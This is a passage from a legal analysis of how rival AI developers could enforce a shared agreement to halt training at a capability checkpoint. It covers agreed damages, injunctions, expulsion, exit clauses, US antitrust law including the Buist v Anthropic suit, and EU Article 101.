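A's lost market position easily meets the first requirement. The risk to the public is harder to fit under the second, because the estimate is supposed to cover A's own loss. Under the Restatement's commentary, a substantial sum is also unenforceable if the breach clearly caused no loss, which B would certainly argue if its model proved harmless and sold badly.

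A court may also refuse to enforce a sum that the parties chose to frighten B into complying. Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses* cites a California decision on consumers' late fees, under which a sum far above the loss is an invalid penalty if its main purpose is to threaten someone into complying. California is more lenient with contracts between businesses, but the sum still needs some reasonable relationship to the expected loss.

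### The English test

English law lets the parties to a contract protect interests beyond recovering their own losses. In the UK Supreme Court case *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Makdessi and a partner had sold a controlling stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group for up to $147.5 million. Makdessi promised not to compete with the group. If he did, he would lose the last two instalments of his share of the price, and the buyer could make him sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill. He competed, then argued that both clauses were penalties.

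The court upheld both clauses, although neither reflected the loss from Makdessi's breach. A clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other party has in performance. The buyer had a legitimate interest in Makdessi's loyalty because it had paid largely for goodwill, which depended on that loyalty. The court also strongly presumes that properly advised parties of similar bargaining power who negotiate a contract are the best judges of what is legitimate. A, B and C would probably benefit from that presumption.

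A 1915 case that the judges discussed is even closer to a safety agreement. Dunlop, a tyre maker, required a garage to pay £5 for each tyre it sold below the list price. One such sale could not have cost Dunlop £5, but Lord Atkinson reasoned that widespread undercutting would damage its whole distribution system. A could similarly argue that one breach by B damages every member's confidence that the others are complying.

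However, the UK Supreme Court held that nobody has a proper interest in simply punishing the other side. If a clause is a penalty, an English court will refuse to enforce it rather than reduce it to a reasonable figure, leaving A with ordinary damages.

The parties can sometimes avoid the penalty rule by drafting the payment as a price. If the contract allows training past the checkpoint but charges for it, B commits no breach by training, so the charge can't be a penalty. This would be a serious mistake in a safety agreement, because B could buy permission for the dangerous training and A would have no breach to justify a court order stopping it. Courts also look at the substance of a clause, so calling the payment a price wouldn't be enough.

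### One clause with numbers

Suppose that before signing, A, B and C estimate that each day that one of them does forbidden training would cost each of the others about $1 million in profit. Investigation and a new test would cost about $5 million in total. They agree that a developer in breach pays the other two $5 million plus $2 million for every day of forbidden training. B trained for 45 days, so it owes $95 million.

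If B expects to earn $150 million from those 45 days, it can pay the agreed sum and still be $55 million better off. To deter B, the parties might double the daily rate, which would raise the sum to $185 million.

| Clause | One-day breach | 45-day breach | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million plus $2 million a day | $7 million | $95 million | Good prospects in America and England |
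| $5 million plus $4 million a day | $9 million | $185 million | Doubtful in America, arguable in England |
| $500 million for any breach | $500 million | $500 million | Probably a penalty in both |

The flat sum is about 71 times the estimated loss from a one-day breach. An English court judges the clause as of the date the parties agreed it, so the court could refuse to enforce the flat sum even if B had trained secretly for a year.

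The table shows the central weakness of agreed sums, which is that American law focuses on A's loss, while deterrence depends on B's gain, which may be much larger. English law allows a wider justification, but a judge might not accept the doubled rate. The parties could choose English law and record in the contract how they reached the figure and why they need to protect confidence in the agreement.

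The money could be paid into a public fund to remove A's motive for a false accusation, but the sum would then be harder to defend as compensation for A and C.

### A promise to pay or money in escrow

B could promise to pay the agreed sum after a ruling, or deposit a bond with an escrow agent, who releases the money on the tribunal's instructions. If B has only promised, A may have to enforce the award in several countries, and B may have run out of money by then. With escrow, the agent pays A, and B has to sue if it thinks the payment was wrong.

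The drawback is that B can't invest the deposit in its business. If that investment would earn 5 percentage points more than the deposit earns, depositing $185 million would cost B about $9 million a year. That may be affordable for a leading developer but impossible for a new one, especially if slow detection requires a larger bond.

Escrow doesn't avoid the penalty rule. The UK Supreme Court noted that a forfeited deposit can be a penalty. In sales of land, English law traditionally lets a seller keep a 10 per cent deposit, but in a Jamaican appeal the Privy Council refused to let a seller keep 25 per cent. The bond should therefore secure the sum the parties can justify in the contract.

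Releasing the deposit in instalments could make it easier to accept. In the Makdessi sale, the buyer put $31.5 million into escrow, and the sellers received it in four parts as they restructured the group. B could similarly get back part of its bond each time an evaluator certified a stage of its safeguards, provided enough remained to deter a breach late in training.

### When a court will order a halt

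An injunction ordering a party to stop a breach addresses the danger itself. English and American courts normally refuse injunctions when damages would be enough, so difficulty in proving loss, which can defeat a claim for damages, strengthens the case for an injunction. A clause in which the parties accept that a breach would cause irreparable harm may also help, although courts can disregard it.

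In Estates Gazette's *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, a 1997 decision of the House of Lords, Argyll had closed a Safeway supermarket in Sheffield that was losing about £70,000 a year. Its lease required it to keep the shop open until 2014. The Court of Appeal ordered it to trade again, but the Lords disagreed. Lord Hoffmann gave several reasons:

- Each complaint about how Argyll ran the shop could require another ruling from the court.
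- The court could enforce its order only by punishing contempt, which was a heavy weapon for disputes about running a business.
- The duty to keep the shop "open for retail trade" was too vague, because it didn't specify how much trade was enough.
- Argyll might have to pay the landlord far more than the landlord's loss to escape the order.

Lord Hoffmann contrasted an order to carry on an activity with an order to achieve a result. After building work, a judge can inspect the work and decide whether it meets the contract. A later case reported in Estates Gazette accepted that a court could order a tenant to carry out promised repairs in appropriate circumstances.

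An order that B "train responsibly" would have the same faults as the order to run a supermarket. An order to halt training would be simpler, and English courts are more willing to enforce a clear promise not to do something. But A and B could still argue about what counts as training. B might stop the main run but keep fine-tuning the model on a small set of examples, use the model's answers to train another model, or restart the work under a different project name. A judge would expect each of these to lead to a new application, and B would risk contempt if it misjudged what the order allowed.

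The contract can reduce the number of applications by defining the forbidden work. It could prohibit changing the model's weights or using its output to train another model, while allowing the evaluator's tests and work on safeguards. The evaluator would compare cryptographic fingerprints of the saved weights and report whether they had changed. The contract has to define the checkpoint just as precisely. Holland & Knight (2026), describing Amodei's proposals, gives the example of a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate. A judge would need to know which test measures that rate and what the rate is.

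Lord Hoffmann's last objection is especially important here. If a halt costs B $3 million a day and continued training costs A only $1 million a day, A could offer to release B for $2 million a day. Both would profit, and the dangerous training would resume. The contract should therefore allow training to restart only when an evaluator certifies the safeguards or the tribunal lifts the halt, even if A and B agree otherwise.

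### Suspending or expelling a member

Suspension lets the group withdraw benefits while B remains bound by its duties. B might lose its vote on new standards or the right to advertise itself as a member. B should regain these benefits automatically when the evaluator confirms that it has completed the corrective plan, so that its competitors can't prolong the suspension.

Expulsion is a poor remedy for a dangerous breach. It releases B from the duties it has just broken, and unless the contract says otherwise, the evaluators leave and A loses its right to require a halt. If B wanted to leave anyway, it could break the agreement on purpose to avoid a long notice period. An expelled member should therefore owe at least the same continuing duties as one that resigns.

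Expulsion also deters B only if B values membership. The law makes FINRA membership compulsory, but without such a law, A, B and C would have to make their agreement valuable in other ways.

| Benefit of membership | What B would lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat information | Early reports of attacks and flaws in models | Withholding an urgent warning could endanger the public |
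| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | A rich developer can carry its own losses |
| Procurement | Sales to governments and companies that buy only from members | Buyers may make an exception for the best model |
| Legal safe harbour | Protection from certain claims | It usually needs legislation |

Procurement looks strongest, because many buyers can apply the condition without access to B's secrets. Members should still pass urgent threat warnings to an expelled developer and withhold only less urgent material, such as detailed research.

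The effect of expulsion also depends on what the safe harbour protects against. Holland & Knight suggest that developers may need legislation to protect pacing agreements from antitrust claims, since existing statutes give only partial protection. But an expelled developer that no longer coordinates with anyone would have little need for that protection. Protection from lawsuits by customers or victims would matter more to it, but taking compensation away from victims is a serious harm to accept for stronger discipline among developers.

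A and C compete with B, so a joint decision to exclude B can also raise competition problems. An independent tribunal should make that decision, after B has had a chance to correct the breach.

### What an exit clause should contain

Courts often allow a party to end an open-ended commercial contract on reasonable notice, even if it has no exit clause, and B would have good reason to argue for a short notice period. A serious breach by one party may also entitle the others to treat the contract as over. A, B and C should replace these general rules with their own.

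1. Grounds. Any party may leave on full notice, but it may leave faster only if the law forbids it to comply or a tribunal finds that another party committed a serious breach.
2. Notice. The period starts when the party tells the others and the evaluator in writing.
3. Explanation. The departing party publishes its reasons, lists the safeguards it intends to change and lets the evaluator comment. Developers have weakened safety pledges without clearly announcing it, so a general statement isn't enough.
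4. Surviving duties. The party keeps others' information confidential, except when a regulator needs it or there is urgent danger. It keeps its records, takes part in pending disputes and maintains safeguards on existing models. The escrow agent holds its bond until the time for making claims has passed.
5. The others' response. The remaining parties may suspend a duty that no longer makes sense without the departing party, or leave in turn.

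The last right should take effect only after a delay, because if B's resignation immediately freed A and C, both might resume dangerous training before checking whether B intended to. A 30-day review would give them time to decide whether an agreement between the two of them was still worth keeping. They could also suspend the duty to wait for each other while keeping the duties on security and incident reports.

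A requirement to give full notice must not create a loophole for planned breaches, but it should not bind a developer permanently either. Holland & Knight list directors' fiduciary duties among the legal risks of pacing agreements, and a board may struggle to justify an irrevocable promise.

### Why short notice empties the agreement

Suppose B's training run lasts 120 days and the model reaches the cyber checkpoint on day 70. The table shows the latest day on which B can resign and be free of its duties by then, assuming the duties end when notice expires.

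| Notice period | Latest day to resign |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 40 of the run |
| 60 days | Day 10 of the run |
| 90 days | 20 days before the run |
| 180 days | 110 days before the run |

With 30 days' notice, B can watch the model improve for 40 days, resign, and continue past the checkpoint without stopping. The rule then binds B only when its model turns out to be less capable than expected. With 180 days' notice, B has to decide whether to resign long before it has results from this model, and the other parties get a much earlier warning.

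Even a 180-day notice period doesn't stop a developer that plans ahead. B could also file a new resignation every month and cancel each one just before it took effect, which would give it a chance to leave every month. The clause should therefore let a party cancel a resignation only if the others consent.

The better solution is to attach the duties to the model. If B begins training a model before its resignation takes effect, the checkpoint continues to apply to that model until an evaluator certifies its safeguards or B deletes it. The same should apply to any new model built from that model's weights or trained mainly on its output. The notice period for future models can then be fairly short without releasing B from its duties on the current one. Evaluators must keep their access during this period so that they can check whether B is complying.

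### Easy exit and hard exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a company or organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to improve it, which he called voice. Leaders take complaints seriously when members can leave, but there are also fewer complaints, because unhappy members can go instead. Those who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses their criticism, which is the most useful.

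Loyalty can delay exit and give voice time to work. Rival developers have little reason to feel loyal to one another, so the contract has to provide some of that delay.

Easy exit makes a cautious board more likely to try an agreement, because it can leave if the standards prove unworkable. A developer that thinks the others have become careless can also threaten to leave unless the standards improve. But a reckless developer can make the same threat. B could tell A and C that it will leave unless they relax the checkpoint, and if they fear its departure enough, B's voice weakens the agreement. Hirschman's argument explains why leaders would listen to B, but it doesn't imply that B will ask for more safety.

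Making exit hard protects the standards from that threat and gives B a reason to report problems instead of leaving. However, it also discourages developers from joining, and A and C might ignore B's reasonable complaints about a faulty test once B is locked in. B then needs real ways to object, such as an independent review of the test and a vote on the next version.

Making exit moderately difficult may be worse than making it either easy or impossible. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reply to Hirschman's followers, argues that leaders respond to dissatisfied members when leaving is easy and also when it's impossible, and that the main problems arise in between. The argument concerns public services, where people who can't leave have a strong reason to organise, and three rival companies may behave differently. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a moderate exit fee would be a good compromise.

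A, B and C can set different exit terms for present and future models instead of a single price for exit. They could begin with a six-month trial on easy terms, with any model already in training still covered. After that, B could withdraw future models from the rule on 180 days' notice, but it could not withdraw a model in training at any price. This would give a cautious board a way out while preventing B from leaving just when the checkpoint required it to stop.

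## Competition law and agreements among rival developers

Even if developers A, B and C draft good clauses on remedies and exit, courts may refuse to enforce them. The three compete for the same customers, and since 1890 American law has restricted agreements between competitors to produce less. If a judge found their agreement illegal, the developers might owe damages to their customers, and B would have a strong reason to ignore the tribunal.

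### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains some trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that separate businesses made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

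Courts judge reasonableness in one of two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain types of agreement without examining their effects, because agreements of those types nearly always do harm. Rivals who fix prices, divide up customers or jointly cut output usually fall under this rule, even if their motives are good. Under the rule of reason, the court studies the market and weighs the agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to it. Felstead notes that courts apply the rule of reason in most American antitrust cases.

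A joint pause looks like a cut in output because, while it lasts, customers get weaker models than they would under competition. In *NCAA v Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court called restrictions on price and output "paradigmatic examples" of what the Sherman Act forbids. Holland & Knight think much depends on how the developers frame their deal. A court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable.

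The *NCAA* case also gives developers some support for arguing that their agreements should be judged under the rule of reason. The court applied that standard to limits on televised college football because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limits down. The parallel with AI is also limited, because each developer can build a model without its rivals' consent.

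The Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general, competitors and customers can sue as well, and private plaintiffs who win normally recover three times their loss. A favourable statement from one agency therefore protects the developers only from action by that agency.

### Why the engineers' safety argument failed

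The most difficult precedent for a safety agreement to overcome is *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, and that people might die when badly designed structures failed.

The Supreme Court refused to weigh the argument that competition itself is dangerous, even under the rule of reason. In its view, Congress had already decided that competition makes goods better and safer as well as cheaper. A defendant can still defend its rule by showing that it helps competition.

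The best argument A, B and C have is that they need an agreement to prevent a race to the bottom. An economist would accept this as a good reason for a common rule, but a judge who follows the engineers' case may refuse to consider it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, one respondent says the decision arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against competitive harm at all.

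The developers could instead argue that their checkpoint improves the product. Business customers may pay more for a model that is unlikely to attack their systems, and a common test would help them compare models. A court could properly consider this benefit because it concerns what buyers get. But the argument supports a shared test much better than a shared halt, and it leaves out the people who buy nothing from any developer and would suffer most from a catastrophe.

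### Four ways to pause

Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of coordinated pausing, two of which involve contracts. Felstead assesses all four under section 1.

| Version | What the developers promise | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To one another, to pause after a failed test | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
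| Common auditor | To the auditor, to pause when told that any developer's model has failed | May work like a joint cut in output, but with an arguable case for the rule of reason |
| Pausing required by law | Nothing to one another | No violation |

A developer that decides on its own to pause doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, even if a rival then copies it. In *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed not to compete, because each had stayed out of the others' territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because parallel behaviour doesn't by itself suggest an agreement. Developer A could therefore announce a pause, and developer B could follow. But if A announced that it would pause provided B did, and B publicly accepted, a plaintiff could present the two announcements as an agreement.

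Using a common auditor may not avoid this problem, even though the developers sign nothing with one another, because courts can find an agreement among rivals when each one's signature depends on the others. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to hold back products from discount warehouses, and each agreed on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. In 2000 a federal appeals court accepted that the makers had an agreement among themselves. The link between rivals is even clearer in Alaga and Schuett's proposal, where the auditor would tell developer C to pause because developer B's model had failed.

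Felstead thinks the developers would have a better case if the auditor were independent and used objective tests that left it no discretion. That conflicts with what B wants in a dispute about a faulty test, where somebody has to use judgment. One way to reconcile the two is to give a second expert, chosen by neither the accused nor its rivals, discretion only over whether the first test followed the published method.

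The rule between A, B and C is also easier to defend than the coordinated versions, because it stops only the model that passed the checkpoint. The others continue to compete, so customers lose less. But it is still a promise between rivals to limit development, and a court might not apply the rule of reason to it.

The safest pause is one that the law requires, but the developers would first need such a law. They may lobby for it together, because American law protects joint lobbying even when it is meant to hurt competitors. An official's encouragement is not enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that the officials had no power to grant immunity. The President's signature on the White House Accord would probably not protect its signatories either,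 but they need protection less than A, B and C would, because the accord does not oblige any of them to wait for another.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter promises that it will stop competing with, and start assisting, a suitable project that is close to artificial general intelligence. Felstead treats these two commitments separately. Stopping would be OpenAI's own decision and so outside section 1, even if customers had one fewer developer to choose from. Assisting requires the other project to accept help, and the Charter expects the two to settle the details in an agreement. That agreement might limit OpenAI's output in concert with a rival.

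Felstead says only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, and that caution is fair because nobody has seen such an agreement. The timing would make it look worse, since OpenAI would leave the market just when another company was about to lead it. The Charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The parties might do better to let OpenAI keep selling its own products and limit its help to securing the rival's model.

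### When the penalty is the violation

Even if the developers' safety standard is lawful, they could break the law in how they punish someone who ignores it. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v FTC* (1941), dress designers and fabric makers had organised against shops that sold cheap copies of their designs. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. Members refused to sell to shops that the guild listed as offenders.

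The Supreme Court upheld an order to disband the scheme, objecting that the guild had become an "extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments. The members argued that copying was wrong and perhaps unlawful, but the Court held that even if it was, they could not police it by boycott. The arrangement between A, B and C would share much of the guild's design, with evaluators in place of the shoppers.

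In *Silver v New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who relied on them, and refused to tell him why. Ordinarily this would have been an illegal boycott. A federal statute required the exchange to police its members' conduct, which might have excused the order, but the Supreme Court held that it did not, because the exchange had given Silver no notice, reasons or hearing.

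A fair hearing mattered in *Silver* because a statute had already given the exchange powers that rivals normally lack. No such statute covers A, B and C, so a fair hearing would not make a boycott by them lawful.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v Pacific Stationery* (1985) is more encouraging. About a hundred office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler. They expelled Pacific, also without notice or a hearing, and Pacific lost its share of the yearly profits, although it could still buy from the wholesaler. The Supreme Court declined to condemn the expulsion automatically, because a plaintiff first has to show that the group has market power or controls something that a business needs in order to compete. The lack of a hearing didn't decide the case either way.

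Three leading developers are in a weaker position under that test than a hundred stationers, because they probably have market power and B could allege this in its complaint. They can control whether membership gives access to anything essential. Expelling B from a shared safety seminar resembles the expulsion in *Northwest*, while cutting it off from advanced chips resembles what the guild did.

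A later case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v Hydrolevel* (1982), shows the danger of letting a company help judge a rival's product. McDonnell and Miller dominated the market for a boiler safety device, and one of its executives sat on the committee that interpreted the society's safety code. He helped to arrange an official-looking reply to a question about the code, suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company used the reply to win customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although the society had gained nothing. An evaluator that let one developer's engineers draft its report on a rival's model would run the same risk.

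### Which sanctions are safer

These cases suggest that a sanction becomes riskier as it takes away more of what B needs to compete, and as A and C have more say in imposing it.

| Sanction | Legal risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective plan | Low | An evaluator limits the plan to the model that broke the rule |
| Publishing the finding | Low if the finding is accurate | Each customer decides alone how to respond |
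| Suspending a vote or a membership label | Low to moderate, and higher if nobody will buy without the label | B gets it back automatically once it corrects the breach |
| Agreed payment | Moderate | The money goes to a public fund |
| Expulsion | Moderate to high, depending on what B loses | Essential services stay open to non-members |
| Joint boycott by A, C and suppliers | Very high | Each supplier makes its own choice |

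The agreed sum most likely to survive as liquidated damages under contract law was based on the profit that A and C would lose for each day of forbidden training, but in an antitrust case the customers' lawyer would describe the same clause as rivals compensating one another for competition. Paying the money into a public fund weakens that accusation, but it also weakens the claim that the sum is compensation. This is another reason to choose English contract law, which has a wider test.

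Competition law also affects procurement. Each customer may decide for itself to buy only from members, but if A and C persuaded several large customers to promise this together, they would be close to organising a boycott like the guild's.

The hearing can also reveal commercial plans. Felstead warns that rivals who exchange projected release dates or pricing plans may compete less, even without agreeing to do so. B's training records will often show when its next model is due, so a confidentiality ring protects A and C as well as B.

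### An illegal promise gives B a defence

If the tribunal orders B to pay and A asks an American court to enforce the award, B can argue that the underlying promise broke the Sherman Act. In *Kaiser Steel v Mullins* (1982), a coal producer had promised to pay into a union's health and pension funds based on how much coal it bought from certain other producers. When the funds sued for the money, the Supreme Court let the company argue that the promise was illegal, and said that courts must not enforce illegal promises.

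Arbitration helps only partly, because the award may still be challenged on public policy grounds. B might therefore sign the agreement, gain a reputation for safety, and object on competition grounds only after a tribunal rules against it. If the duty to halt were held unlawful, a severability clause would at least preserve the duties on security, testing and incident reports.

### Buist v Anthropic

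The first test of these questions in AI came on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing. Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

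The plaintiffs claim that the developers made the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the lesson of the engineers' case.

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the executives said about the law. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and going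 ahead without one as proof of intent. They cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint.

The public replies look like weak evidence of an agreement. Endorsing a slower pace does not commit a company to delay any particular model, and the defendants will no doubt cite *Twombly*. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, since weeks of joint work go beyond parallel behaviour, but the work may have concerned testing or security. The subscribers also have to show what they lost. Pricing the improvements a chatbot would have had without the alleged deal is about as difficult as pricing A's losses from B's extra training.

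Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. In Felstead's terms, they accept the first and fourth versions of pausing and challenge the second and third.

By late October the parties were arguing about who should hear the claims. SpaceXAI wanted to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and on 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). That dispute does not concern whether a slowdown agreement existed or was lawful.

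### Do developers need an exemption?

The developers have taken different positions on antitrust exemptions. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver. Altman said in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* that OpenAI could begin without an exemption or legislation. Yet Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

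Enforcers past and present were unenthusiastic. Mondaq collects their remarks from that September:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use both to keep out newcomers.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.
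- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor under President Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Critics outside government were blunter. The standfirst of *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

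There is a good case that existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and reports of flaws in AI models are very similar to that information. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a legal analysis by the lawyer Miller, also finds more room for joint work than the argument about a waiver implies. Felstead himself expects most joint testing and incident sharing to survive a challenge. One expert in the Chamber of Commerce survey said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

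The opposing argument is that uncertainty can deter companies from projects that would probably survive a court challenge, because defending them may take years and cautious lawyers may advise against them. Anthropic was already asking for guidance in 2024. That December the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000 and had included "safety zones", such as one for collaborators with no more than 20 per cent of a market. *Buist* gives the worry some support, since the plaintiffs used Amodei's request for permission as evidence against his company, and other executives may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

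Much of this disagreement disappears once the two sides specify which agreement they mean. Kanter's assurance is persuasive about sharing vulnerabilities, but it offers little support for a contract that stops B's training. Few of the enforcers' remarks directly address such a contract, and Mondaq's analysis concedes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle questions about pace, output or release dates.

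Guidance from the agencies is the obvious compromise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were rewriting their old guidelines, and in September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Most of the experts surveyed in mid-November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance, which suggests the agencies had not yet published any.

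A, B and C needn't wait for it. Under the Justice Department's business review procedure, companies describe a plan and the department states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. A, B and C should submit the penalties along with the safety rule, because a favourable letter about joint testing would not cover expulsion. Subscribers could still sue, though a court might find the letter persuasive.

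### Partial protection for joint research

Congress has already reduced Sherman Act liability for some joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act grew out of a 1984 law meant to stop antitrust fears from holding back American technology. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to companies that make or carry out a contract for a joint research venture, so a court can't condemn the venture per se. Defendants who win may recover their legal fees. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of the venture, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss instead of triple damages. A notified joint testing venture that cost customers $40 million would therefore owe $40 million instead of $120 million.

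Felstead thinks the statute would cover shared methods for attacking models to find their flaws, and common measures of robustness. The statute excludes sharing price and sales information that the venture doesn't need, restricting marketing or distribution, and dividing markets. He reads these exclusions as denying protection to development pauses. Informal cooperation without a contract may also fall outside the main protection. Standards bodies get similar protection, but it does not extend to the companies that take part in them.

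He proposes a narrow amendment for pauses that respond to a defined safety trigger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This would suit A, B and C well, whose checkpoint and 30-day provisional halt already have most of these features. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a separate exemption for exchanging information or assistance about frontier risks, modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity statute. Its draft would let the agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct, but customers could not sue over exempt conduct. Neither proposal would be safe without a limit on penalties, because even a lawful pause could lead to a boycott that breaks competition law.

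### Article 101 of the EU treaty

The European Union's rule looks stricter at first. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission applied this rule and fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

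Article 101(3) then provides an exception that the Sherman Act lacks. The companies have to prove four things:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

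Around 2000 the Commission approved an agreement in which most European washing-machine makers agreed to stop making their least efficient models. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on electricity bills, and found that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. A, B and C could make a similar argument about uncertified AI models, but the benefit would be harder to estimate than electricity savings because experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

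The third condition would probably cause the most trouble. B could ask why each developer could not wait on its own, and the others would have to show that competitive pressure makes this unrealistic. The argument that failed for the American engineers can at least be considered here. The fourth condition favours a rule that halts one model over a rule that halts everyone. A separate EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements on the reasoning, quoted by Felstead, that consumers benefit from more effective research. It does not exempt most agreements to limit output.

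If the developers fail any of the four tests, the offending part of their agreement is automatically void, and the Commission can fine each of them up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Their choice of tribunal also matters. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against the International Skating Union, which threatened skaters with long bans for joining competitions it had not approved. Skaters could challenge a ban only before an arbitral tribunal in Switzerland, where no court would check the ruling against EU competition law, and the Court held that this made the infringement worse. B has much more say in a contract it helped to write than skaters have in their sport's rules, but A, B and C would still be wise to seat their arbitration where a court can apply Article 101.
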